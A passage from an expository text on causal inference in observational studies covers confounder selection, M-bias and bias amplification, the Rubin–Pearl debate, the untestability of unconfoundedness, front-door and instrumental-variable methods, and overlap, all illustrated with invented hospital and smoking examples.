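Adjusting for a cause of the treatment can also increase the bias from an unmeasured confounder, which is called *bias amplification* or Z-bias. Suppose unmeasured frailty affects both dose and stay with coefficients of 0.5, which produces a bias of 0.25, and the doctor on duty again affects the dose with a coefficient of 0.6. Adjusting for the doctor increases the bias to 0.25 / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.39. Differences between doctors create variation in dose that is unrelated to frailty. Among patients of the same doctor that variation is gone, so frailty accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences in dose.

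Adjusting for a real confounder can also increase bias if another confounder remains unadjusted. Suppose some doctors also give better care, so that the doctor on duty affects the stay directly with a coefficient e. Without adjustment the bias is 0.25 + 0.6e, and with adjustment it is 0.39 whatever e is. For positive e, adjusting therefore reduces the bias only if e is greater than about 0.23.

### Reading every coefficient as an effect

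Medical researchers often report the coefficients of all the variables in a regression, typically in the article's second table, and discuss each one as the effect of a risk factor. Epidemiologists call this the *Table 2 fallacy*. The researchers chose the other variables so that the treatment's coefficient would estimate its causal effect, but this doesn't ensure that the other variables' coefficients estimate causal effects too.

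In the hospital example, a linear regression of death on drug and severity gives the drug a coefficient of −7.5 percentage points, which is its total effect. The coefficient on severity is +37.5 points. But 42% of severe patients die, compared with 9% of mild ones, so if nothing confounds severity and death, the total effect of severity under the doctors' usual prescribing is 33 points. The coefficient is larger because the regression holds the drug fixed, which leaves out the effect of severe patients getting a helpful drug more often.

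Confounding makes the problem worse. In the graph with wealth and genes, adjusting for severity and insurance gives the right effect for the drug. But severity's coefficient also includes the association that runs from severity through genes and heart disease to death. Adjusting for severity and insurance leaves that path open, so we have to choose an adjustment set separately for each effect.

Reinhammar and Waernbaum (2025), in *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, found this kind of reading in medical journals. One team studied which patients with multiple sclerosis got severe COVID-19. They found no statistically significant association between severe COVID-19 and the drugs used to slow multiple sclerosis, and concluded that this supported staying on the drugs.

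### The dispute over adjusting for everything

In a 2007 paper in *Statistics in Medicine* on designing observational studies to resemble randomized trials, Donald Rubin recommended *propensity scores*. A case's propensity score is its probability of getting the treatment, given its measured variables. Comparing cases with similar scores balances those variables between the treated and the untreated. In 2008 the epidemiologist Ian Shrier wrote to the journal, using the M-shaped graph to ask whether the method could increase bias. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that it could. He added that in a very large sample the scores give the same result as adjusting for the variables directly, so they do not settle which variables to choose. The biostatistician Arvid Sjölander made a similar case. Rubin replied in 2009 that leaving out some of the measured variables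 was "nonscientific ad hockery".

The best argument for Rubin's approach is that researchers seldom know the graph, and the most common serious error is to omit a confounder. A coin toss balances everything that came before the treatment, so a study that imitates a trial should try to do the same. *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (Rubin, 2008) adds that researchers should design the comparison without looking at the outcomes, and should often reject a data set because it lacks key variables. Deciding in advance to adjust for everything that came before the treatment also stops researchers from picking the variables that give the answer they hoped for. Rubin considered M-bias rare, because the unadjusted comparison is unbiased only if the two hidden causes are exactly unrelated. The statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that social science has many exact zeros of this kind,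 and wrote on his blog that he did not fully understand Pearl's objection to adjusting for pre-treatment variables (Gelman, 2009).

Pearl's best example comes from Rubin's own work on the litigation against American tobacco companies. Pearl (2009), in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, notes that the first variable on Rubin's list for adjustment is seat-belt use. Seat belts cause neither smoking nor lung disease. People wear them partly because they respect social norms, which may affect whether they smoke, and partly because they care about their health, which may affect their lungs. Adjusting for seat-belt use makes these two attitudes associated with each other. Pearl concedes that this M-shaped structure may rarely occur on its own, but argues that larger graphs contain many M-shaped parts. He also rejects Rubin's claim that Bayesian statistics requires conditioning on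 everything observed. A Bayesian's prior knowledge includes knowledge of causes, which is sometimes a reason to ignore a measurement. Rubin himself, for example, would not adjust for a mediator.

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the bias with and without adjustment in linear models. In one of their graphs, which Pearl calls a butterfly, the collider is also a confounder. With all six coefficients at 0.2, the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. When they varied the coefficients, keeping them all equal, adjustment gave the smaller bias in 75% of the possible range. They also doubt Pearl's example, because people who care about their health probably smoke less, and if so, seat-belt use is worth adjusting for. They conclude that adjusting for all pre-treatment variables is reasonable except in extreme cases. However, the 75% is a share of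 the possible coefficient values, so it doesn't show how often adjustment gives the smaller bias in real studies.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their algebra but disputed their conclusion. He calculated that the M-bias adjustment creates is 21–33% as large as the confounding bias it is meant to remove when the coefficients are between 0.2 and 0.3, and 94–137% as large when they are between 0.6 and 0.7. He seems to have made a slip, since the formula he prints gives 20–30% and 69–92%. By either calculation, the two biases are of similar size when causes are strong.

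Pearl also sees no reason to expect positive correlations between the hidden causes more often than negative ones. The sign affects whether adjusting for the collider helps. If the hidden causes are correlated at 0.2 and all the coefficients are 0.2, adjusting reduces the bias to 71% of its original size. If the correlation is −0.2 instead, adjusting raises the bias to 113%. But if both signs are equally likely in this example, the bias after adjustment averages 92% of the original, so adjusting still reduces it slightly on average.

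Both sides now accept the mathematics but still disagree about how much researchers know. Researchers who don't know what a pre-treatment variable affects will usually do better to adjust for it. If they know it affects neither treatment nor outcome, as with seat belts, they have good reason to leave it out, unless it is a proxy for an unmeasured confounder.

### When the graph is only partly known

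In 2011, Tyler VanderWeele and Ilya Shpitser proposed a rule for researchers between these two positions. Their *disjunctive cause criterion* is to adjust for every measured pre-treatment variable that causes the treatment, the outcome, or both. The researcher has to know whether each variable causes the treatment and whether it causes the outcome, but not how the variables affect one another.

If any set of the measured pre-treatment variables is valid, the set that the rule selects is valid too. This is because, if a backdoor path remains open after adjusting for all the measured causes, its chains and forks must run through unmeasured variables, so no other choice of measured variables could close them. Its colliders must be causes of the treatment or the outcome. Leaving such a collider out would not help either, because an arrow or chain of arrows leads from it to the treatment or the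 outcome and provides another open path.

If no set of measured variables is valid, the rule isn't guaranteed to remove the bias and can make it worse. Suppose a researcher studying education and diabetes has measured neither family income nor the mother's genes. The rule includes the mother's diabetes because it is a cause of the child's diabetes. With all coefficients at 0.5, adjusting for it shrinks the bias from 0.125 to −0.07. But if the mother's diabetes affects the child's with a coefficient of only 0.1 and the other coefficients stay the same, the bias grows from 0.025 to −0.07.

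Inoue and colleagues recommend a modified version with two additions. The researcher leaves out *instrumental variables*, which are related to the outcome only through the treatment, since adjusting for them amplifies bias. The researcher also includes stand-ins for an unmeasured common cause, even if they cause nothing themselves. Here is how four rules treat some variables from the hospital and from the tobacco dispute:

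| Variable | All pre-treatment variables | Common causes only | Disjunctive cause | Modified disjunctive cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (affects drug and death) | adjust | adjust | adjust | adjust |
| Frailty score that doctors prescribe by | adjust | leave out | adjust | adjust |
| Pharmacy shortage (affects drug only) | adjust | leave out | adjust | leave out |
| Walking stick (sign of unmeasured frailty) | adjust | leave out | leave out | adjust |
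| Seat-belt use (middle of an M) | adjust | leave out | leave out | leave out |

The modified rule does best on these examples, but it requires more knowledge. Calling a variable an instrument means claiming that it has no direct effect on the outcome and that the two share no cause. Inoue and colleagues add that a variable with a weak effect on the outcome can amplify bias almost as much as a true instrument, and that the two kinds of variable are hard to tell apart. None of these rules makes it possible to adjust for an unmeasured variable.

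### Letting the data choose

In *Reporting of Confounder Selection in Observational Studies*, Correia, Mascarenhas and colleagues analyse leading journals from 2003 to 2023. They distinguish subjective judgement, statistical criteria and causal models as ways of choosing confounders. Statistical criteria take several forms. In *stepwise selection*, a program adds or removes variables one at a time according to their p-values or how well the model fits. In *univariable pre-filtering*, the researcher keeps each variable that is significantly associated with the outcome when tested alone. In the *change-in-estimate* method, the researcher keeps a variable if including it changes the estimated treatment effect by more than some threshold, often 10%.

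None of these methods can distinguish a confounder from a mediator or a collider, because the distinction depends on the direction of the arrows. The change-in-estimate method would select almost every harmful variable described above. Adjusting for fever moved the estimate from −0.25 to 0, and adjusting for the doctor on duty raised the bias from 0.25 to 0.39. Adjusting for the middle variable of an M with coefficients of 0.5 moves the estimate by 13% if the true effect is 0.5. Shrier and Platt note that stepwise selection might also strongly favour including previous injury in the warm-up study.

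The change-in-estimate method has a further problem when the researcher measures the effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) with and without treatment. Suppose the hospital had assigned the drug by coin toss, eliminating confounding. The odds ratio would be 0.47 among mild patients and 0.67 among severe ones, but 0.68 for all patients together, outside the range of the two groups. An odds ratio can therefore change when a researcher adjusts for a variable that is not a confounder. Risk differences do not have this problem, and here they would be 5 percentage points among mild patients, 10 among severe ones and 7.5 overall.

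Stepwise selection and univariable pre-filtering are common. Reinhammar and Waernbaum reviewed articles from 2020 and 2021 in *The Lancet*, *The BMJ*, *JAMA* and their associated journals that mentioned both risk factors and regression. Of 58 articles that set out to explain an outcome, 13 used stepwise selection, 11 used univariable pre-filtering, and six of these used both. Only three showed a causal diagram. The most common approach was to include a list of variables fixed in advance, for reasons that varied. The sample is small, and searching for "risk factor" probably finds more data-driven studies than searching for a particular treatment would.

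Researchers also combine causal graphs with changes in the estimate. *Identifying Host-Characteristics and Management Risk Factors*, a 2026 study of a herpesvirus outbreak among horses in California, used DAGitty to identify sex, breed and age as the minimal adjustment set. It then considered ten other variables and kept those whose removal changed the odds ratio by more than 10%. If the graph was right, the first three were enough, and the second step could only add unnecessary variables. Evans, Chaix and colleagues (2012), in *Combining directed acyclic graphs and the change-in-estimate procedure*, instead use changes in the estimate to check the graph. They work out from the graph which variables should change the estimate, and revise the graph if others do. They also advise against using odds ratios for this purpose.

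Once a researcher has a valid adjustment set, statistical selection can help if the set has too many variables for the sample. Reinhammar and Waernbaum note that algorithms can then use the data to find a smaller valid set, and that keeping the variables that predict the outcome may be more efficient than keeping those that predict the treatment. Inoue and colleagues warn that the usual confidence intervals may be wrong after such a selection because they don't account for using the data to choose the model.

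### When no single set works

When a treatment repeats over time, there may be no valid set even if the researcher has measured every confounder. In the earlier example of Monday's and Tuesday's doses, the solution was to change the weights on Tuesday's symptoms. Putting both doses and the symptoms into one regression not only removes part of Monday's effect but can also invent an effect. Suppose an unmeasured infection affects both symptoms and outcome with coefficients of 0.5, Monday's dose affects symptoms with a coefficient of 0.5, and neither dose nor symptoms affect the outcome. The regression gives Monday's dose an effect of −0.17, because symptoms are a collider between dose and infection. The method with changed weights still gives zero, provided the researcher also compares only patients with the same Monday dose when estimating Tuesday's effect:

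P(y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | x₁, x₂, z) · P(z | x₁)

With an unmeasured confounder, the most direct solution is to measure something more, such as family income in the study of education and diabetes.

If that is impossible, a mediator may help through the front-door formula, which an earlier section introduced with smoking, tar and cancer. Here is how it works with numbers, which are invented and make smoking far less dangerous than it is. Out of 1,000 people, half smoke, and tar builds up in the lungs of 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. These are the shares who get cancer:

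| | With tar | Without tar | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 5% | 6% |

The crude difference between smokers and non-smokers is 13 points, but a gene that causes both smoking and cancer may explain some of it. To find the effect of tar, we adjust for smoking. Half the people smoke, so the cancer rate would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% if everyone had tar, and 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 5% = 10% if nobody did. The effect of smoking on tar has no confounder, so it needs no adjustment. If everyone smoked, 80% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10% = 14%. If nobody smoked, 20% would have tar, and the rate would be 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 10% = 11%. Smoking therefore causes 3 of the 13 points, and the gene accounts for the other 10.

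The formula's answer depends heavily on the assumption that smoking affects cancer only through tar. Suppose there is no gene, and smoking adds 10 points to the risk of cancer by some route other than tar. The table would be the same, but the true effect of smoking would be 13 points and the formula would still give 3. In the hospital, the mediator might be the amount of drug in the blood. The formula would fail there if frail patients clear the drug more slowly, because frailty would then affect the mediator directly.

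An instrumental variable can also give the effect when a confounder is unmeasured. Adjusting for the doctor on duty made the bias worse, but in a linear model the doctor can serve as an instrument. The doctor changes the dose by 0.6, and if the dose's effect on the stay is −0.2, the doctor changes the stay by 0.6 × −0.2 = −0.12. Dividing −0.12 by 0.6 gives −0.2, however strongly frailty confounds dose and stay. The method requires that the doctor on duty affects the stay only through the dose and shares no common cause with the stay. Pearl points out that without an assumption such as linearity, an instrument generally gives only a range for the effect.

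The range can be narrow. Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 patients to a drug and another 1,000 to a control group that cannot get it. In the drug group, 900 patients take the drug and 190 of them die, while 300 patients die in the control group. If everyone in the drug group had taken the drug, between 190 and 290 would have died, depending on how many of the 100 who refused it would have died on it. So the drug would save between 10 and 110 lives per 1,000, whatever made those patients refuse, as long as assignment affects survival only through taking the drug.

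Without an instrument or a measured confounder, the range of possible effects is much wider. Among the hospital's 1,000 patients, 165 of the 500 treated died. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients might have died on the drug, so treating everyone could have led to between 165 and 665 deaths. Similarly, treating nobody could have led to between 90 and 590. The drug might have prevented up to 425 deaths or caused up to 575. A range of this kind always includes zero, so it can't show whether a treatment helps. If the doctors are sure that the drug never kills anyone, the range shrinks to between 0 and 425 deaths prevented. Anything narrower requires an assumption about how strong the unmeasured confounders are, which is the subject of sensitivity analysis.

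## Why data cannot show that every confounder was measured

The hospital's adjusted death rates, 22.5% with the drug and 30% without it, give the drug's effect only if conditioning on severity leaves no open backdoor path from drug to death. That includes any path through unrecorded or unknown variables, even if nobody drew it in the graph. The researchers don't have to measure every common cause, since conditioning on one well-placed variable can close a path. But they do have to know that they haven't missed a path, and they can't learn that from the hospital's records.

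### Two hospitals with the same records

Imagine a second hospital, where the drug does nothing. Some of its patients have a hidden trait, say a weakness of the heart that no test picks up. Everyone with the trait dies within the month and everyone without it survives, with or without the drug. The patients divide like this:

| | Treated, with trait | Treated, without | Untreated, with trait | Untreated, without |
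|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 95 | 40 | 360 |
| Severe | 160 | 240 | 50 | 50 |

Only the patients with the trait die, including 5 of the 100 treated mild patients and 40 of the 400 untreated ones. These counts, and all the others, match the first hospital's records. Adjusting for severity therefore gives the same estimated benefit of 7.5 percentage points, or 75 lives. But the drug has no effect, because the 255 patients with the trait would die whether everyone got the drug or nobody did.

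The false benefit arises because doctors treat patients with the trait less often than others with the same severity. They treat 11% of mild patients with the trait and 21% of those without it. Among severe patients, the figures are 76% and 83%. This can happen even if doctors don't know about the trait. If it makes people pale, and doctors hesitate to give a strong drug to pale patients, that is enough to open the path drug ← trait → death.

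A trait that only raises the risk of death can produce the same data as one that decides who dies. Suppose that at each grade of severity, a quarter of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones are frail. Among mild cases, 20% of frail patients die and none of the others do. Among severe cases, 70% of frail patients die and 30% of the others do. The drug still has no effect, and the deaths again come to 5, 40, 160 and 50.

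Hidden variables can make a drug look worse than it is as well as better. For every effect in the range given earlier, from 425 deaths prevented to 575 caused, we can invent a hidden trait that reproduces the hospital's table. We only have to choose how each patient would have fared under the treatment they did not get, and let the trait represent that outcome.

Pearl's 1995 paper calls an effect *identifiable* if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables together determine it uniquely. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, we need only find two sets of equations that fit the graph and produce the same recorded data but different effects. The two hospitals are such a pair, for a graph in which a hidden variable may affect severity, drug and death. In the first hospital the hidden variable affects none of these, which the graph allows. A statistical test is a calculation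 on the records, and the records are the same in both hospitals, so no test can distinguish a drug that saves 75 lives from one that saves nobody.

This doesn't show that the drug is useless or that the two hospitals are equally plausible. A doctor may have excellent reasons to doubt that any such trait exists, but those reasons must come from outside the table.

In terms of potential outcomes, unconfoundedness requires that 5% of the 400 untreated mild patients would have died if they had taken the drug, the same rate as among the 100 who took it. In the second hospital, 10% of them would have died. Since none of the 400 took the drug, the records are consistent with either figure. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) therefore calls unconfoundedness "fundamentally untestable without additional assumptions". It uses "assessing" the assumption to mean running extra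 analyses that may support or undermine a result, which a later section covers. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a formal test, but the test requires a randomized trial to compare with the observational data.

Checking candidate variables one at a time can't detect a confounder that is missing from the list. Pearl describes a criterion that declares treatment and outcome unconfounded if every variable that the treatment doesn't affect is either unassociated with the treatment, or unassociated with the outcome among cases with the same treatment. *Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) points out that this works only under a closed-world assumption, meaning that the list of variables already includes everything relevant. The hospital could rule out eye colour, blood group and a hundred other variables this way without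 examining the trait.

### What a larger sample changes

With 1,000 patients, the usual 95% confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from about −13.5 to −1.5 percentage points. With a million patients in the same proportions, it would run from −7.7 to −7.3. If the drug does nothing, both intervals exclude the true effect, and the larger study makes the wrong estimate look far more certain. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in which patients were sampled. A larger sample reduces that variation but does not block the path through the trait, because the trait occurs in the same proportions.

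Bayesian statistics has the same problem. Someone who starts out thinking the two hospitals are equally likely will still think so after a million patients, because the records are equally probable in both. According to Pearl's 2009 overview, a prior belief about causes keeps its influence at any sample size, whereas an ordinary prior belief, such as a guess at a death rate, matters less as data accumulate.

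### No causes in, no causes out

The assumption that every confounder was measured has to rest on knowledge from outside the data. Nancy Cartwright (2011), in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, sums this up as "no causes in; no cause out", meaning that a causal conclusion needs at least one causal premise.

Cartwright's 1989 book gives the reasoning, and the lecture notes *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* reproduce it. She starts from a formula on which C causes E if and only if C makes E more probable in every population that is uniform in all the other causes of E. In the second hospital, the only other cause of death is the trait. Patients with the trait all die and patients without it all survive, whatever their treatment, so applying the formula correctly shows that the drug has no effect. Someone who believed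 that severity was the only other cause of death would compare patients of equal severity and conclude from the same formula that the drug saves lives. A researcher therefore needs to know the other causes of E before using the formula to test whether C is a cause.

Even with that list, a researcher needs causal knowledge to decide which causes to hold fixed. Dialling a friend's number makes the phone ring, and the ringing makes the friend pick up. But if we hold the ringing fixed by comparing only cases in which the phone rings, dialling seems to make no difference. Cartwright's corrected formula holds the ringing fixed only when the dialling didn't produce it, so we have to know what made the phone ring on each occasion.

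She adds that some methods, such as adjusting for the direct causes of the treatment, do not require a full list of the causes. But the claim that the shorter list is complete is still a causal claim.

Cartwright writes that in a randomized trial, much of the support for such claims comes from the procedure itself, whereas other methods bring it in from outside. She doesn't think outside support is necessarily weaker. Researchers may know enough about the mechanisms and the setting to assume that no *strong* unknown cause is present, and sometimes they can shield a study from unknown causes. The hospital could do this by having a doctor prescribe the drug without meeting the patients, seeing only their severity grades. The trait could then affect the prescription only through the grade, so adjusting for the grade would close the path even if nobody discovered the trait.

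In *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, Cartwright thinks that in many cases we can argue very well for the causal assumptions we need. But she has seen no such argument that rests on rigorous methods alone, and the good ones combine many kinds of evidence. That seems right for the hospital too. The evidence that adjusting for severity is enough might include interviews with doctors, a check of what the ward's software shows them, and laboratory work on how the disease kills, none of which would be in the table of 1,000 patients.

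### The chance that nothing is missing

In the early 1990s, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, and separately Pearl and Thomas Verma, argued that a large enough sample can sometimes reveal causes without any knowledge of the subject, provided the distribution is faithful to the causal graph. For example, if a variable V affects the treatment and is independent of the outcome among cases with the same treatment, this is evidence against a hidden common cause of treatment and outcome.

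In *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, Robins and Wasserman point out that the argument for inferring causation from data assumes a reasonable chance, before anyone looks at the data, that treatment and outcome have no unmeasured common cause. They prove that if this chance is small relative to the sample size, the data alone do not identify the causal relationships, even if faithfulness holds.

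A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why sample size matters. Suppose there are 100 possible hidden common causes of drug and death, each with an independent 5% chance of affecting both. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. If at least one does, V and death will be associated among patients with the same treatment. Suppose this association is equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and +50 percentage points. A study of 1,000 patients can't distinguish an association of less than about 3 points from zero, and the true association has a 6% chance of being that small. If the study finds no association, it is therefore about ten times as likely that there are hidden causes with a small net effect as that there are none.

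With 100 possible common causes and 100,000 patients, the two explanations would be about equally likely. If there were 200 possible common causes, the study would need around 3 billion patients for the explanations to be about equally likely.

Robins and Wasserman argue that it is realistic to assume only a small chance that no confounder went unmeasured, because the world contains so many possible confounders that at least one very likely affects both variables. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably establish or rule out a small effect, and that even a fairly large association doesn't justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

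If every common cause counts as a confounder, however weak, the list of confounders is almost never complete. An incomplete list is acceptable if the missing variables cause little bias. In a standardized linear model, a common cause with coefficients of 0.1 on both the treatment and the outcome creates a bias of only 0.01. But weak confounders can add up. If there are 25 of them and the signs of their biases vary at random, the total bias is typically around 0.05. If the biases all have the same sign, the total is 0.25, as much as a single confounder with coefficients of 0.5 would create. This could happen in a study of vitamin pills, whose users may also eat a little better, sleep a little more and see a doctor a little sooner. So an estimate can be noticeably biased even if no strong confounder is missing.

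### "We adjusted for many variables"

Researchers often respond to doubts about confounding with a long list of the variables they adjusted for, and sometimes point out that adjustment hardly changed the estimate. *Multiple Regression Analysis of Unmeasured Confounding* (Knaeble and Hughes, 2025) discusses a study in which each extra quarter-cup of rice in children's diets was associated with 15.6% more arsenic in their urine. Adjusting for measured variables such as age and sex lowered the figure to 14.3%.

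The remaining confounders may change the estimate by more than the point or two that the measured ones did, because the measured variables are not a fair sample of all the confounders. Researchers adjust for the variables they have, and nearly every data set includes age and sex because they are easy to record. A family's water supply may matter much more for arsenic exposure. Knaeble and Hughes note that adjusting for further variables could perhaps change the estimate by an arbitrarily large amount, and that even an infinitely large sample would not identify the effect, because rice consumption was not randomized.

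The length of the list matters only if the variables on it are related to the missing confounder. Suppose unmeasured frailty affects both the dose of a drug and the length of stay, with coefficients of 0.5, and the drug has no effect. The researchers have recorded various signs of frailty, such as a walking stick or a recent fall. Each sign has a correlation of 0.3 with frailty, and their errors are unrelated:

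| Adjusted for | Remaining bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 |
| 1 sign of frailty | 0.23 |
| 10 signs of frailty | 0.14 |
| 50 signs of frailty | 0.05 |
| 50 variables unrelated to frailty | 0.25 |

Adjusting for fifty weak signs removes most of the bias if their errors are unrelated, so a long list of variables can protect well against confounding. But if all fifty signs come from one nurse's hurried impression, they share the nurse's mistakes, and adjusting for all of them does little more than adjusting for one. A reader who knows only that the researchers adjusted for fifty variables can't tell which row of the table applies. Adjusting for some variables also makes the estimate worse, as it did with the doctor on duty, and a long list makes it harder to find comparable treated and untreated patients, which the next section covers.

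A better defence describes how people came to get the treatment. If the hospital's researchers can say what doctors look at before they prescribe, and show that the data include all of it, adjusting for four variables may be enough. Without that evidence, even a list of four hundred variables may still omit a confounder.

### Can anyone defend a whole graph?

Pearl accepts that causal conclusions from observational data rest on untested judgements. He argues that graphs open those judgements to criticism. In a passage that Gelman (2014) quotes on his blog, Pearl writes that causal diagrams attract the harshest criticism because they make assumptions more explicit than other notations do.

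*Biometrika* published Pearl's 1995 paper with several comments. Cox and Wermuth doubted that researchers had dealt with every common cause. The statistician David Freedman praised the clarity of the new language but stressed that Pearl's causal laws were assumptions that still needed validation. Philip Dawid admired the paper but warned that building the right causal model typically takes "a major scientific undertaking", and that readers might think this work unimportant because Pearl said so little about it. In *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), Dawid asked for a clean separation between the formal language of causation and the intuitive assumptions that people bring to it.

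The economist Guido Imbens argues against relying on large graphs. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, describes the method as giving answers "if you tell me how the world works". He examines Pearl's example of farmers who fumigate their soil. The graph has seven variables, including last year's eelworms and the local birds, both unmeasured, and 10 of the 21 possible arrows. Imbens proposes adding an arrow from birds to yield, because birds may eat the seeds, and one from fumigation to birds, because fumigation may change what the birds find to eat.

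The first of these is enough to ruin the estimate. Last year's eelworms affect both the farmers' decision to fumigate and the number of birds, so if birds affect the yield directly, this path is open:

fumigation ← last year's eelworms → birds → yield

Neither variable in the middle of the path is in the data, so no adjustment can close the path. Whether Pearl's formula gives the effect of fumigation therefore depends on whether birds eat oat seeds. Imbens remarks that in economics seminars it is easy to argue for an arrow and hard to convince the audience that one is absent. He thinks this is especially true in the social sciences, where people act deliberately and nearly everything may affect nearly everything else.

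Imbens also objects to how Pearl defends his examples. In *The Book of Why*, an introduction to causal graphs that Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie, Pearl uses the example of smoking, tar and cancer but leaves it to cancer specialists to judge whether the graph is realistic. Imbens replies that Freedman was not a cancer specialist either, but was willing to argue about the arrows. Imbens also questions the graph himself, because some people's work may expose them to something that both leaves tar in the lungs and causes cancer. If those who use an example won't defend its assumptions, he doubts that many convincing applications will be found.

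Knaeble and Hughes report that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum described a causal graph as an enormous web of assumptions. They accept that no graph is perfect and calculate a range for the effect instead of a single number.

Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, concedes that the complaint about missing real-world examples is largely justified, but blames economists for rejecting graphs. He argues more convincingly that economists also depend on assumptions about which variables to control for. Most of their instrumental-variable studies, for instance, are valid only after adjustment, and good control variables are hard to tell from bad ones without a graph.

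Pearl is right that leaving out the graph does not remove the assumption. An economist who adjusted the oat yields with the same formula, without drawing a graph, would be equally wrong if birds ate the seeds. Imbens could raise the objection so quickly because he could see from the graph where to look. But Imbens is right that stating an assumption clearly is not evidence for it, and a neat diagram can give the opposite impression. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for clinicians, warns that using a particular method can make it seem as if causal conclusions follow automatically.

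Researchers also rarely need every assumption in the graph. In the seven-variable hospital graph, the researchers had to defend only their account of how doctors prescribe. Economists similarly limit their assumptions by looking for situations in which somebody knows how people got the treatment, such as a draft lottery. The graph is then small, and chance guarantees that some of its arrows are absent.

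### A treatment with one meaning

The adjustment formula can mislead even if no backdoor path is open. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper for epidemiologists, explains that the absence of confounding is not enough. The treatment must also be something that could be changed, it must have only one version, and one person's treatment must not affect other people's outcomes. Consistency depends on the last two conditions.

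The statistician Paul Holland's slogan was "no causation without manipulation". Epidemiologists have argued about it when asking whether obesity shortens life. Suppose that 10% of obese people die within ten years, but 7% would die if they lost weight by exercising, and 12% would die if they lost it with pills that damage the heart. A study compares them with similar people who used to be obese, of whom 70% exercised and 30% took the pills. The slimmer group has a death rate of 0.7 × 7% + 0.3 × 12% = 8.5%, so obesity seems to add 1.5 percentage points. But neither method of losing weight lowers the risk by that amount, since exercise lowers it by 3 points and the pills raise it by 2. Critics of such studies conclude that the effect of obesity has no definite value until researchers specify how they would change people's weight.

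Pearl regards this as an unnecessary restriction on science. He points out that nobody can assign earthquakes, but economists would readily write an equation in which the damage depends on an earthquake's intensity. He wrote a column in 2018 about obesity and other causes that nobody can manipulate directly. In his framework, exercise and pills would be separate nodes with arrows to both weight and death, and adjusting for them would give the effect of weight itself.

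That effect may help explain why obese people die sooner, but it doesn't tell a doctor what to prescribe, because no available treatment changes only weight. Cox and Wermuth raised the same difficulty about blood pressure. If we "set" the diastolic pressure (the lower of the two numbers in a reading), presumably we must also set the systolic one, and it is unclear what should happen to the chemistry linked to both. Freedman's example was sex and income. Some people would ask how much Harriet would have earned if she had been Harry, while others think the question makes no sense. When a study is meant to guide a decision, it is safest to define the treatment as something a person could do, such as prescribing an exercise programme.

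### Cases that affect one another

A causal graph usually represents a single person, so it has no place for an arrow from one person's treatment to another person's outcome. Statisticians call the effect of one person's treatment on another's outcome *interference*. Suppose 20% of people catch a disease each winter in a town with no vaccine. In a town where half the people are vaccinated, the disease spreads less, and 5% of the vaccinated and 10% of the unvaccinated catch it. In a town where everyone is vaccinated, 2% do.

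A researcher who studies only the half-vaccinated town finds that the vaccine lowers the risk by 5 points, and would find the same if a coin toss decided who was vaccinated. But vaccinating everyone instead of no one lowers the risk by 18 points. The researcher's estimate is smaller because the unvaccinated people in the half-vaccinated town already benefit from their neighbours' vaccines.

One solution is to treat each town as a single case and compare towns with different levels of vaccination. But a study of 100,000 people in ten towns then has only ten cases. Imbens considers the assumption of no interference implausible in many settings, and notes that researchers often cannot tell what they can estimate without that assumption, even from a large sample.

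### Feedback and the direction of arrows

A causal graph has no loops, but two variables that affect each other can be drawn once for each time point. This works if the records are as frequent as the feedback. If nurses change a patient's drip every hour in response to the patient's temperature, but the chart shows one dose and one temperature per day, then each variable affects the other within a single row of the data. Weight and exercise pose the same problem because each affects the other continuously over years.

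Economists face this problem with prices. Suppose that at a price of p, buyers want 100 − p units of a good and sellers offer p units. The market settles at a price of 50, and 50 units are sold. The next year buyers are richer and want 120 − p units, so the price and the number of units sold both rise to 60. In the records, sales are higher when the price is higher. But if a government had fixed the price at 60 in the first year, buyers would have wanted only 40 units. Imbens points out that in 1930 the economist Jan Tinbergen already distinguished between any imaginable price and the price the market settles on, which is much the same as the distinction between setting a variable and observing it.

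Even in a graph without feedback loops, each arrow has to point the right way, and the hospital's table alone could not show whether severity came before the drug. Usually the order of events determines the direction. For example, Imbens remarks that we don't need an algorithm to learn that education comes before earnings.

However, the order of events can differ from the order of the records. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 smokers quit in the spring, 50 of them because of a cough caused by lung cancer, which doctors diagnose that summer. Doctors make the same diagnosis that summer in 2 of the other 100 who quit and in 17 of the 850 who go on smoking. In the records, 35% of those who quit were diagnosed with lung cancer soon afterwards, against 2% of those who did not, and the quitting is dated before the diagnoses. But the 50 tumours were there before the spring, so for those smokers the arrow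 runs from cancer to quitting.

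## Overlap, measurement error and the estimate itself

Even if the graph is right and severity is the only confounder, the estimate can be wrong, because the adjustment formula uses records of particular patients, and those records can have gaps and mistakes.

### A death rate that the data do not contain

Suppose the doctors give the drug to all 500 severe patients, and 200 die. The mild patients divide as before. The adjustment formula requires the death rate of severe patients without the drug, but there are no such patients. This violates *overlap*, also called positivity, which is the assumption that every kind of case, as defined by the adjusted variables, has some chance of each treatment.

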